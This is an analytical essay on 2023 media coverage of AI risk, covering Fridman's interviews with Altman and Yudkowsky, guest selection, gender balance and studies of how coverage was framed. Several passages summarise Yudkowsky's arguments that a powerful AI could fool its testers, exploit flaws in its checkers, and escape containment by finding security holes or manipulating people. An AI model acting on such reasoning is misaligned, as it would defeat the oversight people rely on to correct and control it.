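In The Singju Post's unofficial *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Fridman asked what safety work went into GPT-4. Altman described months of testing inside and outside the company, then said that for progress to be safe, a system's degree of alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want, should increase faster than its capability. He thought OpenAI had made reasonable progress on this with GPT-4. Fridman didn't ask how anyone measures a degree of alignment, and without a measure it's hard to know what it would mean for alignment to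 grow faster than capability.

He asked instead what Altman had learned from the process about solving the alignment problem. Altman admitted that nobody had yet found a way to align a very powerful system. OpenAI had a method that worked at the current scale, in which people compare two answers and the company trains the model on their choices. But Altman said that this method may do more to make the model useful than to align it, and that safety work and capability work are much harder to separate than outsiders think.

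Altman's central argument was for releasing imperfect systems early, so that the public finds faults OpenAI's own testers would miss and the company makes its mistakes "while the stakes are low". He argued that this also gives society time to adapt and to pass regulation. Fridman raised the main objection and attributed it to Yudkowsky, whom he summarised as believing that it is almost impossible to keep AI aligned as it becomes superintelligent. He asked Altman to "steel man" that case (state it in its strongest form) and then explain where he disagreed.

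Altman said that there was "some chance of that" and that people had to take it seriously or they wouldn't work hard enough on it. He added that many predictions about AI had turned out wrong, and that the only way he knew to solve such a problem was to iterate, learn early and limit the number of situations where people get one shot. He didn't steel-man anything, but recommended one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, probably *AGI Ruin*, which the notes to Fridman's next episode link to. Fridman replied that he too had often seen repeated testing improve people's understanding of a technology. Later, Altman remarked that he often asks people to steel-man a view they really disagree with, and that many can't even pretend to be willing. Fridman didn't challenge him either time.

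Altman also discussed "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He asked Fridman whether it would be safer for takeoff to start soon or in twenty years, and to go quickly or slowly. Fridman said that sooner felt safer. Altman agreed and said OpenAI was aiming for a short wait and a slow takeoff. The usual argument for this view is that computing hardware piles up during a long wait, so a late breakthrough could spread across far more machines at once. Altman said only that a slow takeoff would be harder after a long wait, and Fridman didn't ask why. The conclusion suits a company that wants to build AGI soon, which doesn't make it wrong, but it was worth questioning.

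When Fridman asked what might go wrong, and whether Altman would recognise when a system became superintelligent, Altman turned to present harms. He worried about disinformation and economic shocks "at a level far beyond anything we're prepared for", neither of which requires a machine that tries to deceive people. He said that if language models were already directing opinion on Twitter, nobody would know. Fridman did ask how to prevent that, and Altman mentioned regulation and using more powerful AI to detect it, and said he'd like people to start trying a lot of things very soon.

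Fridman pressed hardest on competition. He asked how OpenAI would resist pressure from Google, Apple and Meta, how it would out-compete companies that took shortcuts, and what would happen given that AGI could earn far more than the capped returns of OpenAI's investors. Altman answered that the cap removed the incentive to chase unlimited value, that other companies would do what they were going to do, and that he expected people's "better angels" to win. Fridman asked whether power might corrupt him. "For sure," Altman said, adding that he neither had nor wanted control of the board. The board dismissed him in November and he returned within a week, so Fridman could have spent more time on who controlled OpenAI.

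Altman himself asked perhaps the sharpest question of the interview, which was whether Fridman thought OpenAI should publish GPT-4 for anyone to copy and modify. Fridman said no, because he knew people at OpenAI. "What does knowing the people at OpenAI have to do with it?" Altman asked. Fridman said he knew they were good people, though he granted that strangers might worry about a few people holding so much power behind closed doors. He also said he feared "fear-mongering, clickbait journalism" would make the company more secretive. Altman thought such journalism bothered Fridman more than it bothered him.

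Fridman also asked about an off switch. Altman joked that it was in his backpack, then said OpenAI could always take a model off the internet. That was a fair answer for the chatbots of 2023, but not for the kind of system that worried Hinton. Fridman's follow-up was instead about millions of users using the product in terrible ways.

### Yudkowsky: no second try

Five days later Fridman published his conversation with Yudkowsky, who began by conceding that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. He said he was now trying to work out what else he might be wrong about.

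Yudkowsky argued that engineers can read every number inside a model like GPT-4 and still know much less about how it works than scientists know about the brain. In most sciences, researchers overcome that kind of ignorance by failing, learning and trying again for decades. With a system much smarter than people, he argued, the first serious failure would kill everyone, so researchers have to succeed on the first try that counts. He said everyone would be dead if the researchers who founded AI research in 1956 had been in that position.

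Altman wants to limit the number of one-shot situations, but Yudkowsky thinks that at least one is unavoidable. Fridman objected that researchers can learn from weaker systems first. Yudkowsky replied that the lessons may not carry over, because a strong system, unlike a weak one, could fool the people who test it.

The next step in the argument concerns using AI to help solve the problem. Developers can train a system only on things they can check. If the checker makes mistakes, a more powerful system gets better at exploiting them, which isn't the same as getting better at the task. Yudkowsky said people are poor at checking arguments about alignment. As evidence, he cited his years of disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which outsiders struggle to tell who is right. A system that earns approval for its arguments could learn to sound right even when it is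 wrong.

After an hour and a half, Yudkowsky and Fridman reached the question of how AI might kill people. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being held in a box by aliens who think so slowly that they barely seem to move. Someone in that position could find holes in the aliens' security, or manipulate the aliens, before they noticed anything. Yudkowsky wanted Fridman to reason as the machine would, but had trouble keeping him on the thought experiment. On LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, one listener recalled him "repeatedly trying to get Lex back" to it. Another advised him to deal with off-topic points quickly and return to his argument before the host could follow up. A commenter on the forum post *Why Eliezer should agree to a follow up interview with Lex* said that none of the analogies were accurate and that both men struggled to understand each other. Many of the forum's readers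 already knew the argument, so newcomers probably found it even harder to follow.

Yudkowsky also had to explain why a machine would want anything harmful. Part of his answer was instrumental convergence, the argument that Hinton would illustrate with a taxi. He added that natural selection rewarded human ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet people don't go through life with that as their goal. Training a system towards a result therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will want it. The process can also reach its target in ways nobody hoped for. Some biologists once expected animals to restrain their breeding for the good of the group, but when selection did favour whole groups, animals killed female young instead.

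Fridman's best objection was that these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so perhaps something deeply human gets into them. Yudkowsky replied that he could learn to imitate less intelligent aliens by studying their speech and still think nothing like them. The disagreement matters because the comparison with evolution is weaker if Fridman's intuition is right. They didn't settle it, but listeners could see where they disagreed.

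Yudkowsky wanted developers to stop the largest training runs, funders to pay for research on what happens inside models, and scientists to find ways of making people smarter. He thought a big enough public outcry might move resources in that direction. Fridman spent the last 17 minutes on ego, mortality, love and advice for the young, whom Yudkowsky told not to expect a long life.

Hinton explained the core of this to Geoff Bennett more clearly, and in a few minutes. The longer interviews added objections, replies and the places where those replies depend on an analogy. Fridman mostly agreed with the executive about method but repeatedly doubted the pessimist.

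### Hosts who brought a counterargument

Dwarkesh Patel prepared to argue against Yudkowsky. In his notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, he says he spent four hours trying to think of reasons why AI might not kill everyone, while Yudkowsky "explained why I was wrong". He also mentions the reasons he still thinks doom is unlikely.

Yudkowsky had just published an article in *Time* magazine calling for a moratorium on further training runs. Patel opened by asking what the point was, since governments probably wouldn't adopt one. Yudkowsky said he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. An argument about alignment would not have brought out this change of mind about public opinion.

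Coleman Hughes, a writer and podcast host, brought in other guests to raise objections. Later in 2023 he put Yudkowsky in a discussion with Gary Marcus, a critic of chatbots, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. In Podchaser's transcript, Hughes listens to Yudkowsky's case, then asks Marcus to respond. Marcus agrees that machines will become smarter than people, though he thinks it might take ten years or a thousand. He objects that talk of machines "wanting things" treats them too much like people, and that it is a presumption to say they will by default want something fatal to humanity and be able to bring it about.

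This exchange took a couple of minutes and directly addressed a step that Fridman and Yudkowsky had talked around for much longer. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson recalls sometimes siding with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus. He also suspected that Hughes had looked for the widest disagreement among people who accept that AI could go catastrophically wrong and don't see talk of catastrophe as merely a distraction from nearer harms. No one in the discussion represented people who do see it as a distraction, though they were a large part of the public argument in 2023.

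### Eight years of Fridman's guests

Two episodes can't show what Fridman's listeners heard over time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests said about AI in episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and decided the final version. The models also labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgement, and supplied premises that speakers left unsaid. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196.

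Of 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. These totals cover eight years, so they don't show the balance in 2023. They also count every conclusion a guest drew, so they don't measure how many guests or how much airtime each view had. Even so, long-term listeners heard many conclusions on both sides.

Pessimists gave slightly more support for their conclusions, with an average of 5.85 premises across all AI topics, compared with 5.47 for optimistic conclusions and 5.33 for neutral ones. The researchers suggest that pessimists on the podcast perhaps felt a need to argue more fully. Fridman's doubts about Yudkowsky and ease with Altman fit that idea, but the gap is only about half a premise.

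To find where optimists and pessimists disagree, the researchers compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on the effects of AI on human relationships. The researchers then used the models to look for root disagreements in the contradictory pairs, meaning those that don't follow from another disagreement.

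| Kind of premise | Share of premises on existential risk | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Guests cited facts more than anything else but disagreed much less about them than about what will happen and what will cause it. Hardly anyone argued about whether human extinction would be bad. Koçak and colleagues point out that a months-long project that brought opposing experts together had reached the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the models just missed unstated values.

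Their main example contrasts Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun argues that personal AI assistants will block manipulation the way spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy answers, in effect, that permanent safety would need enormously complex software to run without bugs for a century or more, and that there is no second attempt after extinction. Altman and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people can recover from its failures.

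LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared in separate episodes. The researchers compared the two men's premises, but Fridman did not, so a listener would have to hear both conversations and make the comparison from memory.

Reducing hours of talk to a chain of premises can also remove a hedge. The study's analysis of jobs uses Altman's March 2023 interview as an example and summarizes his conclusion as a transition that is "not cause for concern". In the transcript, Fridman asks whether job loss is a worry for him, and he answers, "It is." Some minutes later, after describing a world of better and very different work, Altman says he isn't nervous about it at all. The study's summary reflects only the later answer. Fridman heard both answers and moved on to universal basic income.

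Measuring how common such talk was on other podcasts in 2023 is much harder, because the large public corpus of podcast transcripts covers only May and June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

### The complaint about easy interviews

CJR's profile quotes critics of hosts like Fridman. Victor Pickard, a media professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sees no "adherence to journalistic norms" in the genre and asks how listeners can count on reliable information. Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the magazine *Current Affairs*, says a host has a moral duty to know the subject and challenge falsehoods, because the audience may not recognise propaganda. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong, calls Fridman's interviews "glorified PR". She says guests talk to him because he lets them present themselves as they wish, and their fame brings him more listeners.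 If she is right, a host who asked harder questions would soon have fewer powerful guests.

Fridman rejects the standard. He has told listeners that he isn't a journalist, and he compares himself to the hero of Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*, a guileless prince whom worldly people underestimate. Admirers told CJR that they value the attention he gives his guests. McHugh herself acknowledges that listeners can learn something from the show. Its guests increasingly avoid the traditional press, so without soft interviews they might not give any.

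The profile's examples of missed challenges come from politics, where the problem was often a plain falsehood. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the CIA was the world's biggest funder of journalism, and Fridman nodded along. If disagreements about existential risk are mostly about causes and forecasts, fact-checking would settle few of them, and a host does more good by asking how one step of an argument leads to the next. These questions are especially important because speakers leave steps out. In the Fridman study, about a third of causal premises were implicit. By that test, Fridman did reasonably well with Yudkowsky, although the analogies went badly, and less well with Altman on takeoff.

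The journalistic complaint is stronger when an executive talks about his own product. Fridman read to Altman from the safety document OpenAI had published with GPT-4. One test prompt asked for a way to say "I hate Jews" that Twitter would not take down. An early version of the model suggested euphemisms, and the released version still wrote a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. Fridman said he wasn't even sure this was a bad output, because it stated the intention openly. Altman responded by talking about who gets to decide the limits of such systems, and Fridman never asked him why the finished product still wrote the sentence.

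## Who got the airtime, and who did not?

Six men were the main guests in fourteen of the best-known television and podcast interviews about AI in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton gave six of the interviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky three and Sam Altman two, while Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave one each. Four of them help run large technology companies, and the other two warned that AI might wipe people out. None of the six works mainly on bias, surveillance or the treatment of workers.

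Fourteen famous interviews are a poor sample, since some became famous because of the guest, but they suggest what sort of person a casual viewer was likely to come across.

### How a guest gets chosen

Journalists choose experts for more than their knowledge of the subject. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how they choose. Reliability, prominence, good looks and an ability to speak concisely all count. Journalists also pick some experts to lend a report authority, or to say what the journalist already wanted to argue. The researchers complain that this literature pays little attention to what the experts know, which they would expect to matter when the subject is a new technology.

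Availability matters a great deal to reporters on deadline. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* draws on 2019 interviews with British technology reporters. One described a habit, "particularly in broadcasting", of finding someone who speaks well and then relying on them for too long. A new source takes time to find and may not give a usable quote. Some reporters also admitted lifting quotes from other articles or press releases, so one appearance tends to lead to more. Companies make this easy by emailing reporters, one of whom estimated that at least one email a day mentioned AI.

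Universities also offer experts to journalists, but they need a news event to do so. *Tech Leaders Call for Pause on AI in Open Letter* (2023), a tip sheet that George Washington University's press office sent to journalists on 30 March, offered faculty members for comment. The office sent another, *ChatGPT CEO Heads to Congress to Discuss AI Concerns and Risks* (2023), on 16 May, the morning of Altman's Senate testimony. The university presumably employed people who studied AI governance in February too, but in March and May it could offer them as commentators on a news story involving a famous man.

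Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, according to the witness list in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Her job was much closer to the subject of the hearing than most chief executives' jobs are. Coverage of the pause letter narrowed in a similar way. More than a thousand people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. The programme summary in the CNN (2023) transcript for 29 March names two of them, Musk and Steve Wozniak.

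Hinton was an attractive guest. CBS was already calling him the "godfather of artificial intelligence" in March, and his resignation from Google in May gave other programmes a reason to invite him that week. Jake Tapper, Christiane Amanpour and the *PBS NewsHour* all mentioned both the label and the resignation. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though he thought that saying "We're doomed" wouldn't help. But according to the agency's report, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), he was the only one of the three prizewinners who hadn't taken a job with a technology giant, so he had no such job to resign from.

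The label also misleads a little, because someone who hears that "the godfather of AI" fears a takeover doesn't learn that three people shared the prize for this work, or that LeCun, one of the three, thought the fear was misplaced. Famous people could also get a hearing on AI without any connection to the field. In May, The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* called sounding the alarm about AI "a popular pastime", taken up by people as varied as Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger.

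### Five men and forty-two women

AKAS, an audience research consultancy, used GDELT's database to search five million online news articles from 2023 that mentioned AI. English-language media quoted five men (Musk, Altman, Hinton, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI) eight times as often as all 42 women on *Time* magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI combined. On average, each man was quoted about 67 times as often as each woman.

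The comparison is lopsided because it sets a handful of the most quoted men against a whole list of women. News coverage concentrates on a few names anyway. The Reuters Institute counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned the most cited academic AI researchers, 150 from each country, up to September 2019. Ten people received 70% of the American mentions, and ten received 76.9% of the British ones. Comparing either ten with 42 of the others would show an enormous gap even if all of them were men. So AKAS's figure combines the gap between famous and less famous people with the gap between men and women, and it doesn't show how large each one is.

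Some of the quotes probably weren't about AI risk. An article only had to mention AI to be included, and journalists also quote Musk about Twitter and cars, and Huang about Nvidia's results. Altman and Brockman were also at the centre of OpenAI's boardroom crisis in November. The women's list has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it includes the musician Grimes and the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Many sites publish the same agency story, which must also inflate the totals. The quotes come from online text, so their numbers may not match time on air.

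AKAS has a second, less quoted figure that gives a like-for-like comparison. Women featured as experts, contributors or protagonists in AI news a quarter as often as men, making up about one in five of the people featured. That is bad, but it isn't unique to AI. World Economic Forum's *Research shows four in five experts cited in online news are men* (2018) reports the same proportion among experts on all subjects in a week of British online news. However, Australian National University's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026) shows that reporters can do much better when they cover science.

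| Coverage | Period | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI news online (AKAS) | 2023 | about 20% of people featured |
| All subjects, British online news (World Economic Forum) | one week, published 2018 | about 20% of experts |
| Most cited academic AI researchers (Reuters Institute) | 1980–2019 | 6% of researchers, 6.7% of mentions |
| Australian science news (Australian National University) | 2018–22 | 45% of people quoted |

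The Reuters Institute's row matters because it accounts for who was available to quote. Women made up only 18 of the 300 most cited researchers in the two countries, so a reporter who called the most eminent computer scientists would have spoken almost entirely to men. Overall, women's share of mentions roughly matched their share of these researchers, but the eight American women received 11.4% of their country's mentions, while the ten British women received 1.4% of theirs.

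Selection habits can still leave out women who are well known in the field. In 2023 the *New York Times* published a list of the people behind the modern AI movement. It named no women, according to The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys' club*. Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI* notes that the list included Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

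### Company people and independent people

In the same Reuters Institute count, employers mattered far more to news coverage than academic standing did. The roughly 16% of researchers with industry ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations, and there was no significant relationship between a researcher's academic citations and news mentions. Company publicity departments may explain this, but so may companies' recruitment of academics who are already well known. Hinton, a Toronto professor who worked at Google for a decade, fits either explanation.

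Counts made since ChatGPT's release differ on how far companies dominate coverage. Lüders and colleagues examined articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024, and found scientists and business people almost equally represented. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles worked in the commercial technology industry, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. That sample covers January to March 2024, just after 2023, and comes from a single newspaper in the country where most of these companies are based.

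The German study sorted people by type of expertise, which is more useful than sorting them by employer. It distinguished practical knowledge of building AI, scientific knowledge of how the technology works, and professional skill in judging its effects. People with practical knowledge, often linked to AI companies, dominated. So a newspaper can quote as many professors as executives and still include few people who can independently assess a company's claims. *60 Minutes* lacked such a person when it broadcast Google's claim about Bengali.

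Barakat also looked at how reporters described their sources. The people presented as "experts" on what the technology could do were usually company insiders. Academics and campaigners appeared less often and mostly as sceptics, and one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". This is an interpretation of a few phrases, not a measurement, but the pattern is easy to recognise in the Associated Press report on Hinton's resignation, which starts with Hinton and Bengio and includes a critic only when it turns to people who think the warnings are a distraction.

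These counts all cover written news, but a similar count could be made for television. *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV* (2020) describes a public tool, built at Stanford University, for finding out who appears on screen on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Nobody seems to have used it to publish a count of AI guests in 2023. Such a count would miss PBS, CBS and ABC. It would also count faces rather than speakers, so it could include people who were shown without their opinions, as LeCun was on *60 Minutes*.

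Some bookings broke the pattern. A July 2023 panel on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* consisted of Nina Schick, who had written a book about deepfakes; the computer scientist Wendy Hall; Priya Lakhani, who ran an education technology company and advised the government on AI; and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture. Three of the four were women. The presenter asked all of them what kept them up at night, "for good or for bad". Producers who book four guests don't have to decide beforehand which worry matters most.

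### What Hinton said about Timnit Gebru

Television did mention one of the missing researchers in the week that Hinton left Google. Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when the company forced her out after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She was well qualified for an interview. Fortune (2023) lists two Stanford degrees and jobs at Apple and Microsoft before Google, and by 2023 she had founded her own research laboratory. Her departure from Google had also involved a warning about AI and drawn heavy publicity, but it came two years before ChatGPT gave the subject a mass audience.

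Tapper raised Gebru's case within the first three minutes of his interview with Hinton on 2 May. The rush transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) has obvious errors, but the exchange is clear. Tapper said that whistleblowers had been warning about AI for several years, and that one of them, Gebru, "was forced out of Google for voicing his concerns". He asked whether Hinton wished he had "stood behind" the whistleblowers more.

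"Tim is actually a woman," Hinton told Tapper, according to the transcript, which has probably garbled "Timnit". He said "they were rather different concerns from mine" and thought that "it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first". He also said that "their concerns aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of "these things" becoming more intelligent than people "and taking over".

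Tapper next played a clip of Wozniak and asked about regulation. Neither Tapper nor Hinton said what Gebru had warned about, so a viewer who had never heard of her was told only that she was a woman, that she had lost her job and that her worries were less serious than Hinton's. Korn's written story for the network leaves out the exchange.

Hinton's ranking is close to true by definition, since a biased hiring tool isn't an existential risk. But Tapper had asked whether Hinton should have supported colleagues who took a risk, not which danger was greater, and Hinton's only reply to that was his remark about leaving first. The remark is fair but awkward, since Gebru had raised her concerns while still at Google and lost her job.

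Margaret Mitchell, who lost her own job at Google in the aftermath, made that complaint the next day. She told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it "a privilege" that he could jump past the discrimination, hate language and non-consensual pornography already hurting people. "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she said.

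Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was harsher. She told Fast Company that Hinton was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" after failing to support Gebru, Mitchell and others. When the magazine asked her about the CNN remark, she said it was "stunning" to hear this said of harms that fall hardest on Black people, women and disabled people (Hasnain, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*).

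Hinton didn't respond to *Fast Company*'s request for comment. He came closest to answering that week on the *NewsHour*, when he said he didn't want to distract from present harms. That at least partly answers Whittaker, but not Mitchell, whose complaint was about what Hinton did in 2020.

Gebru was also pressing for regulation that month. Fortune reports that she compared the AI boom to a "gold rush", criticising the companies and their motives. Hinton told Tapper that the technology companies were most likely to see how to keep AI under control. The two former Google researchers disagreed about whom to trust, which was a more interesting argument than the one about whose concern was bigger, but no programme is known to have brought them together in a studio to debate it.

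### Whom the coverage left out, and whom it left undescribed

Mitchell and Whittaker object that broadcasters passed over people who study discrimination and labour in favour of company heads and eminent computer scientists. The counts partly support them, since industry had a large share of the quotes, and civil society had a tiny share in Barakat's sample. But the studies behind these counts classify people by job or sex, and none records how many speakers worked on bias. Journalists did quote such researchers in 2023, often to respond to someone else's warning.

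Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology coverage, makes nearly the opposite complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She thinks the press gave far too much space to predictions of extinction and told audiences too little about the people making them. Many of them, she argues, belonged to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism grew up around the forum LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing, and aims to improve reasoning. Effective altruism tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good, and some of its donors concluded that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal to prevent it. Weiss-Blatt credits the growth of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk to money from three very rich backers, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

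She wants reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work, but she doesn't ask them to denounce these people. She accepts that giving this background is hard, because the movements' ideas are full of jargon and take a long time to explain.

The request is reasonable, and CNN partly met it. Korn's story describes the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, as "a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk", but doesn't mention the movement. Weiss-Blatt points out that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Including that would have given readers a better idea of the institute's resources and its independence from Musk.

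The complaint fits some guests much better than others. Yudkowsky helped found the rationalist movement, and audiences new to him would have benefited from knowing that. Hinton, who gave by far the most television interviews, came to his fears after a career spent building neural networks. Weiss-Blatt doesn't count how many stories left the movements out, or how many of the people quoted belonged to them. A speaker's background also doesn't settle whether the argument is any good. She calls the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" but says that their validity hardly matters by now, which is strange because their validity affects how much space they deserved.

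Such labels are also easy to get wrong. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation on British news coverage, describes Altman as a prominent effective altruist, which he was not. The dissertation is a close reading of selected articles, so it can't show how common anything was in the coverage. It also summarises a 2024 paper that complicates the quarrel. In that paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideas of the people building advanced AI, including many who talk about safety, to a family of ideologies that includes both rationalism and effective altruism. Although Gebru and Weiss-Blatt are on different sides, both want audiences to know where these ideas come from.

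A small group can account for much of what a country reads on the subject. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined 74 debate articles in the Swedish press. Academics wrote or co-wrote 31 of them, and most of those academics did not raise existential risk. The four articles by mathematicians were all by the same person. None of the articles by campaign groups or politicians discussed long-term risk. Because people chose to submit these opinion pieces, the sample better reflects who was keen to write than whom editors preferred.

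In *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that*, Meyer (2023) judged in June that the people trying to ward off doomsday "currently command the public A.I. narrative". He saw Whittaker's hostility to the companies and the investor Marc Andreessen's wish to build as fast as possible as powerful rivals to that narrative. His judgment is compatible with counts in which company people do so much of the talking, because some of them were also giving the warnings. Altman signed the statement on extinction, so a programme that booked him got both a chief executive and someone warning of catastrophe, but any count by employer would class him as industry.

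## Did coverage dwell on extinction or on present harms?

Some critics of AI coverage in 2023 said that journalists were frightening people with talk of extinction, while others said that journalists were repeating whatever technology companies told them. These complaints are hard to reconcile. Several research teams have since analysed large samples of articles, the biggest containing tens of thousands. Almost all of this work covers newspapers and news websites, so it is good evidence about what readers came across but much weaker evidence about viewers and podcast listeners.

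### Two complaints about the same coverage

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley argue that AI set off a technopanic, an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They say existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed". They wrote the paper for the Abundance Institute, a think tank, and worry that frightened politicians will pass rules that stop useful inventions. They accept that algorithms can do real harm and that many critics of AI argue calmly.

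They trace the growth of the panic from 2022, when journalists covered a Google engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient, then copyright in AI-made images, then students cheating with ChatGPT. The turning point was February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The two open letters followed in the spring, and news outlets began to compete for the most dramatic headline. *Time* advertised its issue of 12 June with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY".

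Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Lex Fridman in April that there was "a pretty large chance we're not gonna make it as humans". On 30 May he told Britain's Channel 4 that the extinction threat was going mainstream. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, told the BBC that in the worst case for AI, "basically it controls humanity".

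But these examples were chosen because they were extreme, and many come from opinion columns and open letters. They show that alarming claims reached respectable outlets, but nobody knows how many articles about other risks came out in the same weeks, so they can't show that existential risk got most of the attention.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) is much more hostile to the industry but makes a related complaint, that stories of catastrophe hide water use, strain on power grids, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Its evidence is also a handful of headlines.

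Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, thinks that coverage is mostly too soft. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he accepts that some outlets run killer-robot stories but describes coverage overall as "industry-led and generally positive, even uncritical". His institute's 2018 study of British coverage found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found that their country's newspapers treated AI as business news and quoted few critics. A review of 30 published studies, led by Saba Rebecca Brause, found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

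Nielsen acknowledges that most of that research predates ChatGPT. He also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, which swung between great promise and imminent danger, and he thinks these are closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes. His best evidence therefore covers the years before the interviews, while hers covers 2023 but isn't a count.

Both sides wanted more reporting on what AI was already doing. In the Columbia Journalism Review article on ChatGPT coverage, Felix Simon said that sensational stories lead "away from more pressing questions", such as how dependent newsrooms may become on big technology companies. Nick Diakopoulos, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, complained of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". He later co-wrote the two largest studies counting which AI harms the press reported.

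### Before and after ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a baseline from before the interviews. For the study, three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Disappointment with AI was more common than hype, and the most common complaint, mentioned in over half the articles, was the technology's shortcomings. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, and a fifth raised surveillance or privacy. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

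Coverage depended heavily on whom reporters quoted. When everyone quoted had a stake in the product, 71% of articles stressed benefits, compared with 12% when nobody quoted had one. Reporters could offset this by adding their own criticisms. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still stressed costs for this reason, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. An interviewer with a single guest is in much the same position and can also add criticism, as Geoff Bennett of PBS did when he put other experts' objections to Hinton.

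The best evidence of how coverage changed comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the *Daily Mail*. The abstract gives a tenfold rise in attention, but the monthly averages in the paper rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

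The researchers then used software to label every sentence that mentioned AI with "semantic frames", which are linguists' templates for common situations. The template for a warning, for example, has one slot for the person giving it and another for its subject. Language about danger appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after, and the share of warnings tripled.

Those templates also cover crime, weapons and theft, so an article about police catching thieves with AI could count as danger language. Two people therefore read 400 of the sentences, half from each period, and judged where the danger came from. Both found that the share of sentences in which AI was the source roughly doubled, from 35% to 64% in one reader's judgment and from 31% to 67.5% in the other's.

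Much of the increase came from particular abuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. Most of the rest came from sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what the danger was. The share of these sentences roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. They don't fit either side of the argument about extinction and present harms, since they could refer to robots, job losses or both.

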